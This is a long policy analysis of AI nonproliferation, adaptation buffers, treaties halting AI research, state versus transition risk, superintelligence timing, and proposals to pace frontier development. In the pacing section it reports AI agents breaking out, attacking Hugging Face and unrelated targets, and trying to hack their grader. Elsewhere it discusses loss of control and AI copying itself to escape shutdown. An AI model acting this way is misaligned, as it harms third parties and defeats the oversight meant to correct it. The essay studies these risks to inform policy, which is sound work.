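Governments might keep a dangerous AI capability away from most people for a year or two, if open-weight developers cooperate. To keep it away for twenty years, they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers or stop the research that makes AI cheaper. Supporters of restriction and supporters of preparation disagree in large part because they have different lengths of time in mind.

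### Chips, weights and safeguards

The best-known case for restriction is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting AI that could help them kill large numbers of people, much as governments do with nuclear material.

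Under their plan, governments would track advanced AI chips with sales records, features that reveal a chip's location, and cameras that show signs of tampering. Companies would guard their models' weights by limiting each employee's access and watching for insiders who might leak or steal them. They would also have to test their models, filter dangerous answers and check who their customers are. The three writers don't expect any single measure to hold, so they want several layers. For example, a thief who copies a model's weights still needs enough chips to run it.

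The plan lets several responsible countries have advanced AI. Companies would need security good enough to stop a well-financed terrorist group, but not a top-priority operation by the most capable intelligence services. To stop one country from using AI to dominate the others, the plan relies on deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage a rival's project if it goes too far.

Defence alone probably would not be enough, because attackers often have the easier job. A new virus can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine, and power grid operators may take years to patch known flaws.

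The writers also think rival powers can cooperate on this, since none of them gains if terrorists get such AI. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on what their models must refuse to help with, because otherwise an attacker can use whichever country's models are more permissive. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, replies that an attacker could also turn to a third country, so the rules would have to extend well beyond the two. Zheng adds that controls on nuclear material don't transfer well to AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. He would rather block the most catastrophic uses than deny people the technology in general.

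Restricting access is least effective against open-weight release, because guarding weights and adding safeguards no longer help once a model is public. Chip tracking may stop someone who needs a large cluster, but not someone who rents a few servers for a week. Restriction therefore works only if all developers near the frontier agree not to publish their most dangerous models, or if governments force them not to. Since the leading open-weight developers are now Chinese, the United States can't prevent publication alone.

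The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* takes a middle position. It proposes that developers be allowed to release a model more or less openly depending on its risks and on how safe they have shown it to be. Most harmless models would stay open, but dangerous ones would face something close to a ban on open release, at least until developers have safeguards that reliably survive retraining.

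### Why restriction gets harder every year

Toner accepts most of the case for restriction but disagrees about the remedy. She agrees that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that somebody will try, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or even millions of people.

A terrorist needs a model with a fixed level of ability, not the newest one, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. Inspectors therefore have to watch more people and smaller computers each year, as in her uranium comparison, and are more likely to miss someone.

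The training cost formula gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. The table assumes that a capability first costs $1 billion to train, that chips improve 1.4-fold a year, and that algorithmic efficiency improves at either the lowest or the middle rate researchers have estimated.

| Years later | Cost if algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year | Cost if algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
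| 2 | $116 million | $14 million |
| 5 | $4.6 million | $24,000 |
| 10 | $21,000 | Less than $1 |

The last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because small training runs may gain less from better algorithms. But on the middle estimate, inspectors who start by watching a handful of companies would, five years later, have to watch anyone who could afford a car. Even on the lowest estimate, this would happen within ten years.

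The ability to train advanced models has spread before. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 by 2024.

### Making the adaptation buffer longer

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer to make attacks less damaging. To lengthen the buffer, she supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, which delays a capability's wide availability. She also suggests that researchers could give clear warning earlier by getting better at predicting what the next models will be able to do, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps novices.

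If researchers foresee a capability six months before it appears at the frontier, and an open-weight model follows six months after that, the buffer is a year long. Another six months of warning would lengthen it as much as another six months of secrecy, without limiting legitimate users' access. But warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Yet screening of DNA orders in the United States was still largely voluntary that year.

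Her list of preparations includes training the people who run critical infrastructure, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack, developing a universal flu vaccine and stockpiling protective equipment. She calls it a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

She also concedes that the strategy may fail if AI progress is very fast. She would be pessimistic if several new threats, an economic upheaval and a possible loss of control all arrived within a few years. A buffer can also disappear if someone finds a way to make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Moonshot did something similar with its own model, training Kimi K3 further to produce the far more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months later, though this took a lot of computing power.

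The two sides are often closer than they sound. Toner mainly objects to restrictions that last longer than a couple of years. She has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, only want to delay open release by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt. But she thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to restrict access indefinitely.

### What preparation has to achieve

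Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restriction acts on the first two stages. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three:

| Kind of adaptation | Aim | Example for an attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Fewer people attempt an attack | Countries work together to find and prosecute attackers |
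| Defence | Fewer attempts succeed | Grid operators use AI to find and patch flaws |
| Remedy | Each success does less damage | Hospitals have backup power, and engineers practise restarting the grid |

These effects multiply. If every holder of a capability is equally likely to attempt mass harm, going from ten holders to ten thousand means a thousand times as many attempts. Adaptation can fully offset that increase if it cuts the rate of attempts, their chance of success and the damage from each success each by a factor of ten. If it cuts each by only a factor of three, the expected damage is still about 37 times what it was with ten holders.

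Restriction also lowers the total risk, which is the number of holders multiplied by the risk from each. Keeping that number at 1,000 instead of 10,000 helps as much as a tenfold improvement in defence. A government that can do some of both has no reason to choose between them, unless restriction takes away tools that defenders need.

Restricting access can conflict with preparing for spread. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of viruses may stop a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists working to fight disease. Better preparation would let more people safely use a model that keeps this knowledge.

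Preparation also has to be continuous, because the threats change. The same paper describes a cycle in which governments and others identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. With smoking, the cycle took decades even after most people understood the harm. Societies may not have decades to respond to AI, and they can't always learn from a first mistake because some damage is permanent.

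### The price of extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", think resilience should come first. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against what they call extraordinary government intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

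The US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, had all three features. Nobody was known to have carried out an attack with the models, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the executive branch acted alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that such measures lead to stricter ones. Controls on chips don't stop people from downloading models, so a government serious about nonproliferation has to restrict open weights. People can also misuse closed models, so it has to restrict access to those too. It may then need to license releases and control where researchers can work. Since AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, the government may never give up these new powers.

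Restricting access to AI has been compared with restricting encryption in the 1990s. The US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and started a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a good warning about overreach, but encryption mainly protects people, while a model that can design a pathogen may help attackers much more than it helps everyone else.

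Kapoor and Narayanan's other example, automated tools that find software flaws, fits better. For years, anyone could download these tools, which work far faster than a person can. Defenders got more out of them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They accept that limiting access to the newest models can help, but think it gains only a few months, roughly the lag evaluators have measured in hacking. They regard testing before release as a fairly mild measure.

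The best objection to relying on resilience is that governments find it hard to build, which is also one explanation for why they neglect it. A president can restrict one company with one order, but resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies and local institutions, and the US government is not good at this. A plan that depends on competent government can do worse in practice than a cruder plan that officials will carry out. But if a country relies entirely on restriction, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could leave it with no protection.

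Countries also have a selfish reason to prepare. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life. A country's net gain from AI would then depend partly on how much it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption. A government that cares mostly about economic competition could accept this argument without being especially worried about catastrophe.

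### When adaptation isn't enough

Some attacks may have no affordable defence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a society has to survive every dangerous technology that AI makes possible, so even one that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against could be disastrous. Its main example is biological weapons. Even where defenders should eventually win, as in software, attackers may be able to use new tools to exploit flaws before they are repaired.

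This is a serious problem for defence in the narrow sense, but less so for avoidance. Even if no vaccine could arrive in time, someone who wants to release a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all three harder to get. They can't restrict cyberattacks in the same way, because the attacker needs only a computer and a connection. The most worrying case would be a purely digital attack whose damage is severe and hard to repair.

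Losing control of AI is a different problem. Bernardi and colleagues discuss one version of it, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand over their decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval for the most important decisions and removing AI systems that make harmful ones. These measures work only if people can still remove the AI, so they would do little against a system that could copy itself elsewhere or outwit the people trying to switch it off. Toner does not claim that her strategy would work against such a system either.

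Keeping AI away from terrorists doesn't prevent loss of control, because the company that builds the most capable model could lose control of it before anyone else has a copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends controls inside the company, such as cutting AI off from the internet and using other AI systems to monitor it, but warns that competition may lead developers to neglect them. People who think loss of control is likely and irreversible therefore tend to think nobody should build such a model yet.

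### Stopping the research as well

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. They have drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the treaty would ban training an equivalent model in the same way.

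People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, less than half of what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at one byte per parameter, so the rule would also make it harder to run the largest open-weight models unobserved.

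A treaty that limited only computing power would become weaker every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep that capability out of unmonitored hands, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two, and less than one after three. If the computation needed fell sixfold a year, the limit would have to drop below one chip in under two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

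Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold cut for a training run of about 10^22 operations, which would equal more than five years. Officials could anticipate steady progress and tighten the limits, but they might learn of a jump only after somebody had used it. A completely different kind of AI might need so little computation that the limits would not affect it.

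The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban research into better AI chips and into ways to spread training across many small, unmonitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

If it worked, this ban would keep small groups out for much longer than a cap on spending could. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, the cost of a $1 billion training run falls to $10 million in about three years. An imperfect ban that cut those rates to 1.2-fold and 1.1-fold would extend this to about 17 years.

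Enforcing a ban on research is harder than counting chips. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical. Officials would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, track their employment, and place auditors in risky organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Some of this has precedents. Since 1946, US law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped keep its weapons scientists in peaceful work. Even so, the draft concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

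The estimate of how many people to watch also assumes humans do the research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models now can. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to be more intrusive than the one they drafted, and it could not recall the open-weight models people already have.

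The writers admit that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that managed to control superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They also accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty, and propose building up to it in stages.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction can reasonably accept these drawbacks. The drawbacks are much harder to justify for someone mainly worried about hackers, because current models would stay in use and defenders would still have to prepare for them.

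### Two years or twenty

| Approach | If powerful AI is about two years away | If it is about twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips, weights and access | Few developers can afford the most dangerous models, so the main tasks are preventing theft and open release | Controls have to reach small companies and eventually individuals |
| Use adaptation buffers | Each buffer is short, and several threats may arrive together | Governments can prepare for one capability after another |
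| Put resilience first | Most new laws, vaccines and equipment arrive too late | There is time for slow improvements, if governments make them |
| Halt training and research | Governments have to agree almost immediately | The ban has to survive many changes of government and any unexpected discovery |

Toner notes that many supporters of nonproliferation expect such fast progress that restriction would matter only for a short time. If progress is that fast, her objection that restriction can't last is much weaker. But supporters still need a plan for when restriction stops working, because a model that terrorists can't get in 2027 may be easy to get in 2029, whether or not AGI has arrived.

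The proposed treaty, by contrast, is meant to change the date. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems and governments can control misuse. A two-year halt could survive some algorithmic progress, but over twenty years that progress would defeat it, so the treaty has to include the research ban.

How much a short restriction achieves also depends on how early work on defences begins. Suppose a biological capability would normally become freely available six months after it first appears, and restriction stretches this to two years. If the defences take eight years to build and work starts when the capability appears, people are exposed for six years instead of seven and a half. If work started five years earlier, they are exposed for one year instead of two and a half. The restriction shortens the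 exposure by 18 months either way, which is a fifth of the total if governments start late and more than half if they start early. In cryptography, replacement standards were ready before AI found the weaknesses, so even a few months of secrecy could be enough for organisations that switch quickly.

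## Does risk build up while the world waits?

Risk probably builds up while the world waits, but nobody knows how fast. If many people hold dangerous tools and defences are weak, every year brings another chance of disaster, and powerful AI might end that danger. Waiting can still be safer if each extra year makes powerful AI much less risky when it arrives. The best choice could be not to wait or to wait several decades, depending on the yearly risk of disaster and how much safer each year of waiting makes powerful AI.

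### State risk and transition risk

A state risk is a danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has an extra year to do so. A transition risk is a danger that people face once, when moving from one situation to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risks "step risks".

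AI creates both transition risks and state risks. A company that builds the first superintelligence might lose control of it, which is a transition risk. A downloadable model that helps people make viruses is a state risk, because any of its users might try to make one in any year. If companies pause before building superintelligence, people can still use the downloadable model.

In 2019, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from ordinary materials, no government could have stopped everyone who wanted to use one. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce a black ball, which will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments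 become much better at preventing attacks and cooperating. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes an AI version, in which anyone can build a superintelligence on a personal computer.

The hypothesis doesn't settle whether to hurry. Faster research could produce a black ball sooner, but it could also produce the protection against one.

Forethought thinks that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous. Early AI could raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic before anyone has better defences, and war between great powers may be especially likely. Superintelligence might then supply those defences, and either let one country dominate or help several agree on a stable division of power. If so, other things being equal, the world should spend as few years as possible in this dangerous period.

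This danger is fairly small by Forethought's own estimates, in which waiting eighteen more years adds two or three percentage points to the risk of other catastrophes, or about 0.1–0.2 points a year.

### Illustration: how long does waiting pay?

Suppose powerful AI could arrive today with a 10% transition risk, and each year of safety work cuts this risk by a tenth. Meanwhile, the world faces a state risk of 0.5% a year, which ends if the transition succeeds. Another year of waiting pays if

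yearly fall in transition risk > yearly state risk

The first year of waiting cuts the transition risk from 10% to 9% but adds half a percentage point of other risk. Each later year cuts the transition risk by less. After about six and a half years, the transition risk is 5%, so another year would remove only half a point, and waiting longer would no longer reduce the total risk.

Suppose the state risk starts at 0.2% a year but doubles every two years because dangerous capabilities spread. After about three and a half years, the yearly gain from waiting and the yearly state risk are both about 0.7 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile for a shorter time, even though the state risk starts lower.

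| Years waited | Total risk if state risk stays at 0.5% | Total risk if state risk starts at 0.2% and doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 19.3% |

The rule is approximate. In both cases, total risk is lowest slightly later than the rule predicts, but it barely changes around that point. If the state risk stays constant, waiting too long does little harm, and even an 18-year wait is no more dangerous than no wait. But if the state risk keeps doubling, a seven-year wait is more dangerous than none.

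### Does faster growth make the world safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask a similar question about technology in general. They find that faster progress often makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run, even if it is more dangerous at first.

Their simplest model assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Total exposure to risk is then

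X = ∫ [δ(A) / speed of progress at A] dA

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Faster progress reduces X because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. For example, if the world must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5% if the stage lasts 100 years and 4.9% if it lasts 50.

Faster progress helps avoid catastrophe if technology eventually becomes safe enough. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress forever is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but people who kept returning to it would have to survive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs each time.

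This leaves open why later technology should be safer. In a second model, people consume a share x of what technology lets them produce, and give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

where β is greater than both α and 1, and α is greater than zero. Better technology therefore raises the risk if people keep consuming the same share. But if they spend all their extra wealth on safety, the risk falls. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. At first they accept a rising risk, and later they pay to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar idea about pollution. Survival is possible in this model only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough.

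In their simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the illustration above, the first year of waiting lowers the transition risk by more than that.

### When faster growth doesn't help

The result depends on the danger being a state risk, meaning one that builds up the longer the world stays in a dangerous state. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever somebody does it, doing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never doing it would avoid the risk. If several experiments are more dangerous when done at the same time than one after another, faster progress can raise the total.

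Safety spending can change this. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many biological experiments at once, so this protection may cost less if the experiments all happen within the same few years. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and could easily be high.

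The model also assumes that everything affecting safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology gets more dangerous over time, while safety policies improve on a fixed schedule and divide the danger by the square of the time elapsed. Humanity may survive if the danger from technology grows more slowly than the time elapsed, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster. Their example looks more like AI, where companies can speed up research much more easily than governments can speed up laws and treaties.

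2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, overstates the newer paper's results by treating them as proof that slowing down is usually a mistake, because risk has to be "outrun". Pausing one technology is different from stopping all growth, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may do more good than speeding up or slowing everything. They also say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies.

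Critics doubt that wealth will make people safe. According to a forum *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, an early version of the model tied risk to consumption, but the most worrying dangers probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the current version meets this objection. A participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that even rich countries may pay for weapons and dangerous research because they fear being conquered. This seems the more serious objection for AI, since companies and governments already cite their rivals as a reason not to slow down.

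### Bostrom's patient

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation. For humanity, the disease is mostly ordinary ageing and illness, which kill most of the roughly 170,000 people who die every day.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people more expected years of life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

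People can also wait for safety research to lower the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years.

The eight-month figure depends on a questionable simplification, which turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. But about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), because most people are not yet old. With a death rate close to the real one, the same formula gives a wait of roughly ten years from a starting risk of 20%.

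In a more detailed version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety improves fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can finally test the real system. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause once AGI is possible is about nine months. If the death rate doubles around that time, for example because AI has spread the ability to make biological weapons, the best pause is less than four months. But a doubling from 2.5% to 5% would mean about 200 million extra deaths a year, far more than most forecasts of misuse suggest.

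Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, including longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation ignores future generations and what people actually want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

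Bostrom says he is considering only people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he wouldn't argue this is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. But this restriction largely determines the answer. Someone who mainly wants to prevent human extinction would not count ordinary deaths as state risk, since humanity survives them, and so would see much less harm in waiting.

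### Would powerful AI end the danger?

The case for hurrying holds only if powerful AI makes the world much safer once it arrives. If it removed only half of the state risk in the illustration, each year of waiting would add 0.25 points of avoidable risk instead of 0.5, and waiting would be worthwhile for about 13 years. If it removed none, state risk would be no reason to hurry.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all further risks. Such a system might design excellent vaccines and find software flaws before attackers do. But people would still have to build factories, distribute the vaccines and replace old hospital equipment. Other groups might also build their own superintelligences, with less care.

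Some ways of ending state risk, such as letting one country dominate the rest or watching everyone all the time, would replace the danger of misuse with extreme concentration of power.

Another argument for hurrying is that superintelligence can help people handle advanced synthetic biology and nanotechnology safely if it arrives before them. If it arrives last, people have to survive each of the others without its help. But hurrying leaves less time to make superintelligence safe, so *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests also slowing the other dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

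### Do defences improve during the wait?

State risk need not stay constant or rise. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses development and keeps learning about safety. If the yearly state risk falls at a rate m as knowledge accumulates, a pause of length T adds only as much risk as

(1 − e^(−mT)) / m

years at the original level. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, a ten-year pause costs about as much as 6.2 years would have at the starting level.

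In the illustration, suppose better defences cut the 0.5% state risk by a tenth each year, just as safety research cuts the transition risk. Each year of waiting then lowers the transition risk by twice as much as the state risk it adds, so waiting reduces the overall risk for as long as both keep falling. The total state risk would never exceed 5%, however long the wait.

Whether state risk is rising or falling can matter more than its starting level. The spread of dangerous capabilities raises it, while patches, vaccines and DNA screening lower it. Defenders have had some success against hacking, but the main biological defences are slow to build, so the risk from hacking could fall while biological risk rises.

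How long waiting is worthwhile also depends on how people delay AI. If a pause also slows the spread of existing capabilities, so that state risk doubles every four years instead of every two, waiting is worthwhile for almost six years instead of three and a half. If research on cheaper training continues at full speed, three and a half years is more realistic.

### How little the numbers settle

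*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares two yearly figures. Each year of safety research lowers the transition risk, meaning the risk from the arrival of AGI, by about one percentage point, while the state risk, which builds up as the world waits, is only 0.003% a year. The state risk comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage. The safety gain is based on guesses that the transition risk was 50% in 2022 and that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years.

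The state risk excludes engineered pandemics, which the paper counts as a transition risk of a different technology. But once many people can make a pandemic virus, the danger recurs every year. Ord gives engineered pandemics a chance of about 1 in 30 this century. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.03% a year, ten times the original figure but still far below the gain from safety research.

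Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, uses a background risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that falls by 10% a year, with no claim that either is precise. The rule from the illustration gives very different answers for these assumptions:

| Starting transition risk | Yearly reduction | Yearly state risk | Waiting pays for about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth | 0.5% | 6.5 years |
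| 10% | A tenth | 0.1% | 22 years |
| 10% | A tenth | 0.003% | 55 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 0.5% | 22 years |
| 10% | A twentieth | 0.5% | No time |

The last row shows that if safety research achieves half as much each year, there is no longer a case for waiting. This is a problem for anyone who wants a pause but has no plan for using it.

The state risk and the transition risk also have to be risks of the same harm. The biology experts' estimate of 1.5% a year, for example, is for any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and almost all such epidemics would leave civilisation standing. If one in a hundred ended civilisation, the existential risk would be 0.015% a year. The illustration's 0.5% would require about one in three to do so, which seems far too high.

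For someone whose main concern is extinction, 0.5% is therefore probably too high an estimate of today's state risk, at least from biology alone. But if the risk started at 0.015% and doubled every two years, it would pass 0.5% in about ten years.

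## Would slowing the leading companies let others catch up?

If one AI company slows down, its rivals can catch up within months. If all American companies slow down, Chinese developers will probably gain on them, but more slowly, because they have far less computing power and partly depend on American models. A delay of many years would probably need China's agreement.

### From a petition to a training delay

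*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition by employees of AI companies, now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want the US government to help develop the tools for pacing automated AI research in case the world needs them, but they are not yet asking anyone to slow down. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

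On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR's assessment of Anthropic later supported this claim. The other reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

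He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show what can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan is to place outside evaluators in each company first, then set shared limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinate between democracies and authoritarian governments.

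Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). President Trump did not endorse it and answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that Congress build a law on five principles:

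| Principle | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent staff with roughly an employee's access check the company's safeguards |
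| A speed limit on AI building AI | Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Models can't pass certain levels of capability unless safety and security improve to match |

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its training and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that states could still pass stricter laws, and that obeying the federal law would not protect a company from being sued.

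Anthropic has taken three steps of its own. The first is embedded evaluators, who Amodei says have started work. According to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff have access like that of employees, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them.

Evidence for the other two steps comes from Amodei's own account, which Lotz (2026) summarised for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

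### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several such measures. The first three rows come from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and the last from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
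| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |
| Spend at most 15% of computing power on making AI more capable, from January 2027 | About a year before AI research takes off |

These are medians from the group's own forecasting model, with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Still, the differences are large enough to be informative. Postponing a training run achieves little if researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, because the run will be better when it starts. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the waiting period he recommends would provide only a few months, and of these measures only the cap on research comes close to providing the time he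 wants.

Larsen and Dean explain how a company could prove it was obeying such a cap. It would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable shifts most of that to customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse.

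The weak point is classifying each job as safety or capabilities work. An experiment on how to make a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any job with both effects as capabilities work, which would stop companies from labelling such jobs as safety work but would penalise some safety research.

### A limit on what models can learn

Pachocki proposed a different method when he published OpenAI's pretraining loss. Companies would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

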